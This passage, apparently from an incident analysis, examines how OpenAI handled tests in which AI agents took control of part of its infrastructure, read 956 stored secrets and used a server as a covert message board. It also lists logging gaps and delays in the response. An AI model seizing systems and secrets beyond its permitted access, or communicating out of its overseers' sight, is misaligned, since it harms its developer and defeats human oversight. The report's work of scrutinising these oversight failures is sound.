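| Record why a run ended | The investigators found no reason for the mass stop | Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the agents would have reached their goal |
| Log commands outside the agents' reach | The investigators had no such log to compare with the transcripts | They can't exclude subtler falsifications |

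The four-day delay may have been the most harmful of these. OpenAI began stopping the tests only on the evening of 19 July, after agents had taken control of part of its own infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets. The firms might have prevented this by comparing server names on 17 July, if Hugging Face had already found OpenAI's name in its evidence by then.

Better logs would not have fixed an earlier failure, because OpenAI's responders already had the relevant information. When they let the test continue on 27 June, they had already found that the agents were using the server as a message board. More than a week later, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents still did not know about the board. The tests resumed on 7 July.
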